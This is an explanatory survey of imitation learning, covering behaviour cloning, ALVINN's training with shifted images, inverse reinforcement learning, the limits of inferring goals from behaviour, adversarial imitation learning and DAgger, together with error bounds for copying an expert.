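Other tasks gave the same result. In 1995 Michie, in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, summarised a review by Tanja Urbančič and Bratko of cloning in four domains: pole balancing, simulated flight, simulated cranes and the scheduling of telephone lines. In all four, the best clones came from recordings of a single person.

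### The clean-up effect

The flight clones flew very smoothly, although the pilots' logs contained many spurious actions caused by inconsistency and inattention. Researchers used the term *clean-up effect* for a clone performing the task better than the person it copies.

Michie and R. A. Chambers had already described it in 1969, in a passage that Michie quotes. Their program sorted the states of the cart and pole into boxes and counted the person's actions in each box. A person's choices vary even within one box, and a single mistake can bring the pole down. The program always chose the person's most frequent action in that box, the same majority vote as in the junction example, so that the errors would be "averaged out".

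Pruning a decision tree has the same effect. If a pilot's hand slips once at 1,430 feet, a fully grown tree can contain a branch that applies only near 1,430 feet and reproduces the slip. Pruning removes branches that rest on few records or do not improve accuracy. The stray record is then grouped with the records around it, and the tree predicts the most common action in that group.

The vote removes only scattered errors, and only when the same situation is recorded repeatedly. Suppose a pilot makes the right correction 80% of the time in some situation, and the errors are independent. The majority of five records is then right 94% of the time, and the majority of 25 records more than 99.9% of the time. If the pilot instead has a bad habit and makes the right correction only 30% of the time, the majority of five records is right 16% of the time, and the majority of 25 less than 2% of the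 time. More recordings therefore improve the clone in the first case and make it worse in the second. Reaction time is a consistent flaw like the bad habit, so pruning could not have removed it, and the researchers had to allow for it when they prepared the data.

It is uncertain how much of the smooth flying came from pruning. The autopilot set each control to the average of several recent outputs from the trees, and this averaging would smooth the flight by itself.

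The researchers also used the simulator to decide how much to prune each tree. They pruned it a little at a time, testing it after each cut, until it could no longer control the aircraft properly. They wanted the smallest tree that still achieved the goals of the flight. The clones therefore depended on flight tests as well as imitation.

Reports differ on how common the effect was. Michie, summarising the review, writes that it was observed in all four domains, while Bratko writes that researchers "occasionally" observed it in all the domains they had studied. Bratko's more cautious wording fits better with the trouble people had getting clones to work at all.

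Cleaning up the demonstrator's errors can also lower the score. Michie describes a version of the pole-and-cart task in which the score depends mainly on how often the cart crosses the middle of the track. A clone of an expert player kept the cart near the middle, as the expert did, and balanced the pole more accurately. But the expert's small errors, and the pushes that corrected them, had carried the cart back and forth across the middle. The clone made fewer errors, so its cart stayed on one side and it scored poorly. Michie comments that nobody had told the clone of any goal beyond mimicry.

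### Brittle clones

Bain and Sammut report that the flight clones could also fail completely in situations outside the range of the recordings, and they blame the form of the rules. A tree maps a state to an action but does not represent what the action is meant to achieve, so in a new situation it offers no other way to reach the same goal. Even on the standard flight plan, the clones did not learn when to move from one stage to the next, and programmers had to write the code for those transitions by hand.

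Urbančič and Bratko found in their review that the learning program did not reliably produce a working clone from a given set of recordings, and that clones that did work often failed when the task changed slightly. Using a skilled demonstrator did little to prevent either problem. A pilot who keeps closely to the flight plan produces few records of an aircraft that has strayed from it, and a clone needs such records once it has made a mistake. Bain and Sammut note that training with noise makes a clone somewhat more robust, presumably because the disturbances force the pilot to demonstrate some corrections.

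The other remedy was to give the clone goals. Bain and Sammut learned two sets of rules from the pilots' logs. One set described the values the pilot was aiming for, and the other described how the controls affect the aircraft. For the landing, the rules came to 680 lines of code learned from five flights, compared with 8,542 lines from 30 flights with the older method. But the older clone could land the aircraft, while the new one had so far managed only a reasonable approach to the runway.

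Suc and Bratko, in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, also split the problem in two, learning the path the operator steers along separately from the system's dynamics. They found that this usually worked better than copying actions directly. Isaac and Sammut, in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, later reused learned manoeuvres on a flight path that included new manoeuvres. These methods still learn from a skilled person, but they copy what the person is trying to do and choose actions partly by using a model of the machine.

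### A van that learned in five minutes

Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, kept the direct mapping from state to action but changed the training data. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), steered a converted Chevrolet van called the Navlab. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes how he trained it.

The network is tiny by later standards, with 4,950 connections. Software reduces the image from the van's camera to 30 by 32 pixels, which makes 960 inputs. Each input connects to all five hidden units, and each hidden unit connects to all 30 output units, which represent steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

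Instead of switching on a single correct output, Pomerleau trained the network to produce a hill of activity centred on the correct direction. The target for an output unit at distance d from that direction is

e^(−d²/10)

If the correct direction falls halfway between two units, the targets on either side are 0.98, 0.80, 0.54, 0.29 and so on. Two slightly different views of the road then require only slightly different outputs, which makes the task easier to learn. The system steers towards the centre of the hill around the most active unit. In principle this also prevents a clone from averaging left and right and driving into the obstacle, because when the output has two separate hills, the system ignores the lower one and follows a single route.

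At first Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. Generating them took about six hours of computing, and a network trained on gently curving artificial roads had trouble with a real sharp bend. He then trained the network while a person drove, using the camera image as the input and the person's current steering direction as the desired output. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour along the same road and along stretches that were not in its training data.

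### What a good driver never shows

For this to work, Pomerleau had to solve a problem caused by the driver's skill. A person who stays in the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back there, so the network has no examples to follow when it drifts. In his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau wrote that the trainer's accuracy "severely restricts the variety of situations" in the raw data. Theorists later worked out how fast errors of this kind can build up.

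According to the thesis, the first solution Pomerleau considered was to have the driver swerve on purpose and then steer back, but he rejected it as impractical. Somebody would have to switch learning off while the van left the centre of the road and on again while it returned, or the network would learn to swerve as well as to recover. The driver would also have to swerve in many different circumstances, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic. Pomerleau does not report trying this approach or argue that the network would have failed to learn from well-labelled swerves.

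He solved this by creating the missing views in software. In the 1991 version, the program shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of a quarter of a metre, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of place. To keep the perspective right, it moved pixels near the bottom of the picture, which show nearby road, further than those near the top. Each real image became fifteen training examples. The thesis version also rotated the images and chose the sizes of the 14 shifts and rotations at random.

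Each new image needed a steering direction, and the driver had not supplied one. The thesis explains how to calculate it. Assume that the driver's present course leads to a target in the centre of the road, about as far ahead as the van will travel in two to three seconds. For a shifted image the target stays where it is, and the program works out the arc from the van's pretended position to the target. If driving straight ahead for a distance l would leave the van a distance d to one side of the target, the radius of the arc is

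r = (l² + d²) / 2d

At 20 miles per hour, the van covers about 22 metres in two and a half seconds. If the driver is going straight and the shifted image shows the van half a metre too far to the right, then r is (484 + 0.25)/1, or about 484 metres, and the correct response is a gentle left turn.

ALVINN therefore learned its recoveries from a formula rather than from a person's demonstrations, so the user had to trust the formula as well as the driver. Pomerleau compared the formula with measurements of real drivers. At 50 kilometres per hour, drivers who were a metre out of place steered back along arcs with radii between 511 and 1,194 metres, and the formula gave 594 metres.

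The artificial images also introduced an error. Shifting an image sideways leaves a strip at the edge that the camera never captured. Pomerleau's first method of filling it smeared the lane markings sideways, and the length of the smear depended on how far the image had moved, so it predicted the correct steering direction well. The network learned to rely on the smear, which is absent from real images. A better method, which extended the markings along the direction of the road, cut the average steering error on 100 real test images from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

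### Lapses of attention

ALVINN kept a store of 200 examples and trained on each one once per cycle. It then replaced fifteen of them with fifteen made from the newest camera image. Ten of the fifteen it discarded were those on which the network's error was lowest. This kept a long straight stretch of road from filling the store with near-identical examples and teaching the network always to drive straight. ALVINN needed a separate safeguard against the driver's mistakes.

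Used alone, however, that rule would preserve the driver's mistakes. If the driver's attention wanders and the van briefly heads the wrong way, the network's output will differ from the recorded direction, so its error will be high and the example will stay in the store. Pomerleau points out in his thesis that the example could leave only if the network learned to reproduce the mistake. He therefore had the program randomly choose the other five examples to discard.

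This protection works slowly. The fourteen shifted copies inherit the driver's wrong direction, so a single lapse can put fifteen bad examples into a store of 200. In each cycle, random replacement has a 2.5% chance (5/200) of removing any given example. If the network never learns to fit the bad examples, about half of them will still be there 27 cycles later, and the whole of training took only about 50 cycles. The driver does not have to be flawless, but lapses must be rare enough for correct examples to outweigh them.

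Neither the shifting nor the random replacement corrects a driver's consistent fault, because nothing in the data marks it as a mistake. If a driver always keeps half a metre too far to the right, every real image shows the van in that position, and the formula treats the driver's line as the centre of the road. The shifted images then train the network to return to the wrong line whenever it strays.

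For the thesis, Pomerleau tested three networks on a 100-metre section of a paved cycle path. He had trained them on a separate stretch that ended in a long right turn.

| Training method | Result on the test section |
|---|---|
| Camera images only | drove off the right side of the path |
| Shifted and rotated images added | stayed on the path, on average 28.9 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 cm |
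| Shifted and rotated images and a store of past examples | on average 2.7 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 14.8 cm |

The first network's failure may not be due only to the lack of recovery examples. Pomerleau attributes it to overlearning the right turn at the end of training, and the extra images help with both problems by adding variety. The comparison does show that a competent driver and real images were not enough. By this time he was using a different rule for the store, which discarded the example whose removal would bring the average steering direction closest to straight ahead, so a bad example was no longer kept because its error was high.

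Shifting an image cannot add objects that the camera never recorded. One network trained on a highway with grass along its left side had learned to steer largely by the size of the dark patch that the grass made in the corner of the image. When a guardrail replaced the grass, the network's average steering error more than doubled, and Pomerleau writes that it would have left the road and crashed. The driver had made no mistake, but the training stretch was less than two miles long and had not included enough guardrails. Pomerleau responded by adding artificial versions of such rare features to the training images. In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1992), he reports that a network trained this way on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

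## Why imitation learning frameworks presume a good demonstrator, 2000 to 2018

Michie's pole-and-cart clone scored poorly because its only goal was to mimic. From 2000, researchers tried to infer the demonstrator's goal from their behaviour, so that a machine could pursue that goal instead of repeating the actions. This requires an assumption about how the demonstrator's actions relate to the goal, and the simplest is that the demonstrator is good at achieving it.

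### Rewards that make the driver right

Reinforcement learning looks for the best policy for a given reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning as assuming that observed behaviour is optimal and looking for a reward that makes it so.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the test that such a reward must pass. Number the actions so that the demonstrator takes action 1 in every state. A reward R then passes if, for every other action a,

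(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state, P₁ and Pₐ give the probabilities of moving between states under the two actions, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward from following the demonstrator's policy. The inequality therefore requires that no other action, in any state, leads on average to more valuable states than the demonstrator's action.

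If a driver never brakes at a junction where he must give way, every reward that passes the test makes driving through at least as good as braking, so the method treats the driver's error as a goal. If he instead brakes at random seven times in ten, both actions can be optimal only if they are equally good, so he appears not to care whether he brakes.

Many rewards make the observed policy optimal, including one that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. To address it, they prefer the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This relies even more heavily on the demonstrator, because it picks the reward that makes his behaviour look most clearly right. They knew about the problem, and according to The Gradient, they listed suboptimal demonstrators as an important subject for later work.

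### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use inverse reinforcement learning without having to recover the right reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* of the state, such as whether the car has just hit something or which lane it is in:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

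The designer chooses the features φ, and nobody knows the weights w. Let μ(π) be the list of each feature's average discounted total under a policy π. The policy's value is then w · μ(π). If the learner's list is within a distance ε of the expert's, and the weights have a total size of at most 1, the values of their policies differ by at most ε. This holds for all such weights, so the learner can match the expert without knowing what the expert wants.

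The algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy collected so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights put the expert more than ε ahead of all the collected policies. The designer can then mix these policies at random to match the expert's averages, or look through them and pick one.

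Abbeel and Ng say that the expert is trying to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding", and their theorem doesn't require success. In their driving experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The nasty driver was good at what he was trying to do, and the method copied him closely. The collision feature averaged 0.117 in his demonstration and 0.133 in the driving learned from it. The weight on collisions was negative for the nice style and positive for the nasty one.

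Matching averages can also take far fewer demonstrations than copying actions. In a second experiment, the expert was the exact optimal policy on a grid of 16,384 cells, where the reward depended only on which of 64 blocks the learner was in. A simple clone copied the expert's action in every cell it had seen and acted at random elsewhere. It needed many more demonstrations than the new method, which had only 64 averages to match. But the new method was also given a model of the grid, which it could use to compute optimal policies, and the information that the reward depended only on the blocks.

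### Beating the expert with known signs

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), point out that Abbeel and Ng guarantee an apprentice that does almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly". They remove this upper limit on the apprentice's performance by also asking the designer whether each feature is good or bad.

Suppose each feature is scaled so that more of it is never worse. The weights are then all zero or positive, and they can be made to add up to 1. Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game in which an opponent chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert, and the apprentice chooses the policy that does best against that opponent:

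maximise over policies the minimum over weights of [ w · μ(apprentice) − w · μ(expert) ]

Suppose the expert scores 0.4 for safety and 0.6 for speed. A policy that scores 0.5 and 0.7 beats the expert by 0.1 whatever the weights are. Another that scores 0.9 and 0.5 is much safer, but it falls 0.1 below the expert if only speed counts. The first policy ranks higher in the game because its advantage doesn't depend on how much weight safety gets.

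In a driving simulator experiment, one demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, and the other drove slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road.

| Demonstrator | Collisions per second: demonstrator | Matching averages | Known signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Deliberately bad | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0 |
| None | – | – | 0 |

With the bad demonstrator, the game-playing method drove at medium speed and never left the road. It did exactly the same with no demonstrator, so its behaviour seems to have come entirely from the feature signs. When the designer doesn't know a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. If this is done for every feature, any gain on one is a loss on its opposite, the opponent puts all the weight on the features where the apprentice loses, and the apprentice can do no better than match the expert.

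### Expensive mistakes are rarer

A demonstrator who sometimes slips fits none of these pictures of perfect behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make room for slips by giving every route some probability, which rises exponentially with the reward of the route. Researchers often use a version for single actions:

P(action | state) = e^(β·Q(state, action)) / the sum of e^(β·Q(state, b)) over all available actions b

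Q is the total reward that follows from taking an action and choosing well afterwards, and β measures how rational the demonstrator is. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. This model is called *noisily rational* or Boltzmann-rational. Ziebart and colleagues do not use a separate β, because multiplying all the rewards by 5 has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 5.

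If braking at the junction has a Q of 1 and driving through has a Q of 0, a driver with β = 1 brakes with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and a driver with β = 5 brakes 99.3% of the time. The same driver makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If driving through were worse by 5 instead of 1, even the driver with β = 1 would do it only 0.7% of the time.

The model fits the driver who brakes seven times in ten if β times the advantage of braking equals log(7/3), or 0.85. That advantage could be 0.85 with β = 1 or 0.17 with β = 5, and his behaviour at the junction alone doesn't determine which. For a driver who brakes three times in ten, the product is −0.85, so the model implies that he prefers to drive through for any positive β, however much noise that implies. The noisily rational model therefore only weakens the competence assumption. The demonstrator may err, but he must still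 choose the better action more often in each state, as in the majority vote.

The version for whole routes and the version for actions can assign different probabilities when there are several decisions. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Their model, which is the route version, gives each route a probability of one third. The action version splits the probability evenly at the first turning, so the route that branches off alone gets half and the other two get a quarter each.

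"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2008) fitted a model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips held back for testing, the model's predicted route matched an average of 78.8% of the distance the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. Predicting a driver's route doesn't require the driver to have chosen well, but the method still assumed some competence. To save computing time, the researchers compared each recorded route only with a fixed set of "reasonably good paths", and they had already discarded trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular. The remaining data might therefore have contained little evidence of drivers taking roundabout routes to increase the fare.

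### One driver, three explanations

If people make mistakes, we need a way to tell a mistake from an unusual goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines how well behaviour alone can distinguish the two. It describes a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

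For the driver who never brakes at the junction, at least three pairs are compatible:

| Planner | Goal | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best action for the goal | Save time | Drives through |
| Drives through whatever the goal is | Avoid collisions | Drives through |
| Chooses the worst action for the goal | Avoid collisions | Drives through |

The planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour, so no recording of it can distinguish them. Any policy can be paired with any reward in this way, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, so more data, a simulator or a larger network would not help.

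The usual way out of such difficulties is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and their argument goes as follows:

1. Any compatible pair produces the policy when one applies the planner to the reward. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the policy, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
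2. Some silly pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One has a planner that always outputs π and a reward of zero. Another has a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward and a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does. These pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. For any sensible pair (p, R), one can put a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner. The new pair describes someone who wants the opposite and always acts against it. It produces the same behaviour and is about equally simple.
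4. The pair that we would consider sensible is probably more complex than the silly ones, because it has to record exactly how biased people are.

They prove the second and third steps for programming languages in which a few basic operations, such as changing a sign, are short. One can invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but that would build the answer into the language. They state the fourth step as a conjecture and support it with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to specify how strong the effect is for each good. People also disagree about which choices are rational and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. The sign flip doesn't depend on the conjecture,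 so simplicity would fail to identify the goal even if the conjecture were false.

A wrong guess can lead to a large loss. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for every policy there is some reward under which it loses at least half of the largest possible loss. Suppose a car makes a single choice between two actions, with rewards between −1 and 1, so the largest possible loss is 2. If the car commits to either action, it risks losing all of it, and if it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average in the worst case. The bound assumes that no reward has been ruled out, but most engineers can rule some out.

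### How much an extra assumption buys

The argument still allows goals to be inferred. People do this every day and often agree, from which Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and how they tend to fail. Some of these are easy to accept. Anyone who assumes that people act for their goals more often than against them can reject the possibility that a driver always does the opposite of what he wants. But that assumption is not enough to determine whether this particular driver is impatient or has never noticed the sign, which is the kind of question a builder of driving systems has to answer.

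Varying the situation helps if we already know how the demonstrator plans. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that for one noisy kind of planner, demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can identify the reward. Because the theorem assumes a known planner, it addresses the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found but not Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

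Other replies use evidence besides the demonstrations. If the recordings include a measured reward, such as a count of near misses, the user can see directly that the driver scores badly on it. Someone can also rank the recordings from worst to best, as several methods for flawed robot demonstrations require, or choose the better of two clips. If a person who drives through junctions consistently ranks braking higher, that is a reason to think that driving through was a mistake.

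Ranking is also behaviour, so the same theorem covers it. Someone could want one thing and always rank as if they wanted another. Using rankings replaces the assumption that people act well with the assumption that they judge well and answer honestly, which is much easier to believe in many tasks. The Gradient gives the example of a simulated runner, which almost nobody could control by hand, although anyone can see whether it is running properly. Judges still differ, and Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, mention this as a weakness of methods that rely on people to label the quality of each demonstration.

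Behaviour cloning never faces the identification problem, because it copies the driver's failure to brake whatever the reason for it.

### Where the demonstrators came from

Researchers also had practical reasons to assume a good demonstrator. The simplest is that they had turned to imitation because they could not write down a reward. Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. Without a reward, nobody can calculate the demonstrator gap, so the expert is the only standard available. *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior*, another paper by Syed and Schapire from 2007, gives a statistical reason. It assumes in advance that the demonstrator probably does well, though not perfectly, in a model of the task, and this assumption made learning faster in its experiments.

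The assumption was also often true, because the researchers controlled who demonstrated. Pomerleau's van learned from a driver who knew what the recording was for. Abbeel and Ng computed one expert's policy and played the other experts themselves. Syed and Schapire deliberately created a terrible driver. Researchers who choose or program the demonstrator already know roughly how good it is, so they have little need for a method to estimate this.

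Benchmarks later made it normal to use a trained program as the demonstrator. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated robot tasks. The demonstrations came from a program trained by reinforcement learning in eight of the tasks and from a person in the other two. They describe testing only on machine-made demonstrations as very common, and they found that it can mislead because the setting that worked best with a trained program's demonstrations differed from the best one for a person's. On a door-opening task with human data, learning from the states alone even worked better than also using the recorded actions.

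Their scoring also hides the assumption that the demonstrator is good. They set a random policy at 0 and the expert at 1, which makes tasks easy to compare. Suppose that on some task a random policy earns 0, the expert earns 60 and the best possible policy earns 100. A clone that earns 57 scores 0.95, which looks nearly perfect, but the score doesn't show that the expert fell 40 points short of the best policy. Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, defines the whole problem as finding a policy as close as possible to the expert's, and by that definition 0.95 is a good result.

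Researchers disagree about how easy it is to get good demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues write that demonstrating correct behaviour is often easy and cheap, whereas Wang and colleagues say that collecting many optimal demonstrations can be expensive. Both can be right, because a laboratory that needs eleven recordings per task, as Orsini and colleagues did, can be more selective than a company that needs a million.

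### A bad driver acting honestly and a good driver acting dishonestly

In these experiments, the people who controlled the demonstrator usually wanted the learner to succeed, so competence and good faith usually occurred together. But a demonstrator can be incompetent even when the people who control it act in good faith. Syed and Schapire's bad driver hits cars and leaves the road, but nobody is deceived, because the researchers built it, described it and used it to test whether their method could do better.

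In the opposite case, every demonstration is good and the harm comes entirely from how the demonstrations are selected. One of Pomerleau's networks learned to steer by the grass beside a highway and would have crashed where a guardrail replaced it. The training route caused this by accident, but a driver could cause it deliberately by contributing hours of faultless driving and leaving out every road with a guardrail. Every recorded action would be right, so the demonstrator gap would be zero, and a judge who ranked the drives would find nothing wrong with them.

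The noisily rational model is particularly vulnerable to another kind of bad faith, in which the demonstrator makes serious mistakes on purpose. Under the model, the more reward a mistake loses, the less likely it is. If a demonstrator repeatedly does something disastrous in one state, a learner using the model will infer that it isn't disastrous.

### What "adversarial" refers to

The word *adversarial* in *adversarial imitation learning* refers to a contest between two parts of the learning program, not to a hostile demonstrator. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016. A network called the *discriminator* receives states and actions from both the demonstrations and the learner, and estimates the probability D that each came from the demonstrations. The learner acts by trial and error and receives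 a high reward, commonly −log(1 − D), when D is high for its behaviour. Training alternates between the two networks until, ideally, the discriminator does no better than chance at telling the learner's behaviour from the expert's.

The idea behind GAIL is close to Abbeel and Ng's. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes their search for weights as training a classifier to tell the expert from every policy found so far, after which the learner looks for a policy that the classifier will misclassify as the expert. Unlike in behaviour cloning, the learner in GAIL has to act, so it gets feedback on states that its own mistakes lead to.

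Adversarial imitation learning assumes just as much about the demonstrator. In the earlier example, the driver brakes seven times in ten. If the learner currently brakes nine times in ten and meets the junction equally often, the best possible discriminator assigns a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 that driving through came from the demonstrations, and 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9) = 0.44 that braking did. The rewards are 1.39 for driving through and 0.58 for braking, so the learner gets more reward for the dangerous action until it brakes as seldom as the driver does. Wang and colleagues make the general point that the discriminator treats good and bad demonstrations alike, so behaviour that resembles the bad ones also earns a high reward. They add that most methods of this kind do well on benchmarks by assuming that the demonstrations are optimal.

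A learner can also score highly without learning much from the demonstrator. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so a learner collects more of it by making the episode last longer. In five of the ten tasks that Orsini and colleagues used, an episode could end early, for example when a simulated robot fell over, and longer episodes went with better performance. On these tasks the reward did much better than the other reward functions until the researchers corrected for episode length, which suggests that the robots had partly learned to stay upright because each extra step added reward.

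## What can be guaranteed about copying an expert, 2010 to 2025

Behaviour cloning gives a learner no practice in the situations that its own mistakes create, so a cloned driver first encounters them on the road. Between 2010 and 2025, theorists worked out how much reward a clone can lose as a result, and found that the answer depends on whether one counts wrong decisions or wrong episodes.

### One mistake and the rest of the episode

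Suppose that each decision costs between 0 and 1, so an episode of H decisions costs at most H. Let ε be the clone's error rate in the demonstrator's states, meaning the share of the demonstrator's decisions on which the clone would have done something else. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the horizon:

imitation gap ≤ H²ε

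Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, published a short proof of a similar bound at about the same time. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, the argument goes as follows:

1. The clone disagrees with the demonstrator Hε times per episode on average, so at most a share Hε of the demonstrator's episodes contain any disagreement.
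2. In an episode without disagreement, the clone does exactly what the demonstrator does and pays the same cost.
3. After a disagreement, the clone may be in a state that no demonstration contains. Nothing limits what it does there, so the episode may cost it as much as H.
4. Multiplying the share of such episodes by the most they can cost gives Hε × H = H²ε.

With an error rate of ε = 0.01 per step and H = 100 steps per episode, the bound is 100, the largest possible cost. If mistakes never led to unfamiliar states, the clone would on average make one mistake per episode and lose at most 1.

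The worst case can happen if the first mistake is irreversible. A clone that always gets the first of 100 decisions wrong, but would agree with the demonstrator on the other 99, has an error rate of only 0.01 and still loses everything. A clone with a 1% chance of a mistake at each decision loses 37 of a possible 100 on average if its first mistake ruins the rest of the episode.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a milder example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous output. If each error makes the later outputs wrong until another error corrects them, the paper's formula gives 29 expected mistakes in 100 predictions at an error rate of 1%.

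### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Pomerleau had used a formula to teach ALVINN how to steer back from places where the driver never went. Ross and colleagues go back to the expert instead. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works in rounds:

1. Record the expert and fit a policy to the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and store the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
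4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, fit a new policy to the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

After the last round, the user keeps the policy that did best in validation.

The guarantee depends on how easily the expert can recover. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Now imagine handing control from the expert to the learner one decision at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the chance that they disagree, so over H decisions

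imitation gap ≤ uHε

where ε is now the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches. If the expert can always get the car back into its lane before the mistake has cost more than 3, an error rate of 0.01 over 100 decisions costs at most 3. If a mistake can send the car over a cliff, u may be 100, and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning. The new ε may also be larger than the old one, because a single policy now has to fit the expert's answers in a much more varied set of states.

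Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A linear controller learned to steer from a person's demonstrations, using images of 25 by 19 pixels. Training the behaviour clone on more laps did not stop it from falling off, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples each, the controller never fell off.

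In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone therefore never learned what to do right next to an obstacle, and it often got stuck there. DAgger added such states to the data. Its best version covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages 4,200 to 4,300 long.

DAgger depends more on the demonstrator's competence than behaviour cloning does, because the expert has to recommend good actions in states it would never have entered. The planning program could do this because it could simulate the consequences of any action. But a careful driver who has never skidded may not know how to get out of a skid, and DAgger would copy any bad advice the driver gave.

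### Counting episodes instead of decisions

Fourteen years after the quadratic bound, Foster and colleagues showed that ordinary behaviour cloning with the log loss can often avoid it. They use the fact that minimising the log loss amounts to estimating the probabilities of entire trajectories. They measure the error of this estimate by the *squared Hellinger distance*. For two distributions P and Q over trajectories, it is

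D²(P, Q) = the sum, over all trajectories o, of ( √P(o) − √Q(o) )²

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if no trajectory is possible under both. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when the clone gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does.

Suppose the learner chooses from a class of N policies that includes the demonstrator's, and let δ be the probability of failure that the user is willing to accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, behaviour cloning on n demonstrations gives

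D²(clone, demonstrator) ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

The logarithm is the natural one. The bound follows from a standard argument about maximum likelihood:

1. Take a candidate policy at squared distance D² from the demonstrator's. For one demonstration, divide its probability under the candidate by its probability under the demonstrator's policy, and take the square root. The average of this quantity is 1 − D²/2.
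2. The n demonstrations are independent, so the product of their n square roots has the average (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2).
3. Maximum likelihood can choose the candidate only if this product is at least 1. The product is never negative, so the chance of its reaching 1 is no greater than its average.
4. With N candidates, the chance that maximum likelihood picks one at squared distance D² or more is at most N·e^(−nD²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for D² gives the bound.

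The horizon does not appear, because the argument treats each demonstration as one observation, however long it is.

We can now turn the distance into a bound on lost reward. Suppose again that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. Let q be the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator's choices anywhere in an episode, and let R be the largest possible total reward, with 0 the smallest. The clone loses reward only in episodes where it departs, so the imitation gap is at most R·q. The value of q is the same whether we measure it while the demonstrator or the clone is acting, because they behave identically until the first departure. An error rate per decision can differ between the two cases, which is the source of the extra factor of H in the quadratic bound.

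Foster and colleagues show that q is at most 4D², which leads to

imitation gap ≤ 8R log(2N/δ) / n

The constant is larger than necessary, because q is at most D². If g is the probability that the clone would repeat all the demonstrator's actions in a given episode, then D² is the average of 2 − 2√g, and 2 − 2√g is never smaller than 1 − g. This reduces the bound to 2R log(N/δ)/n.

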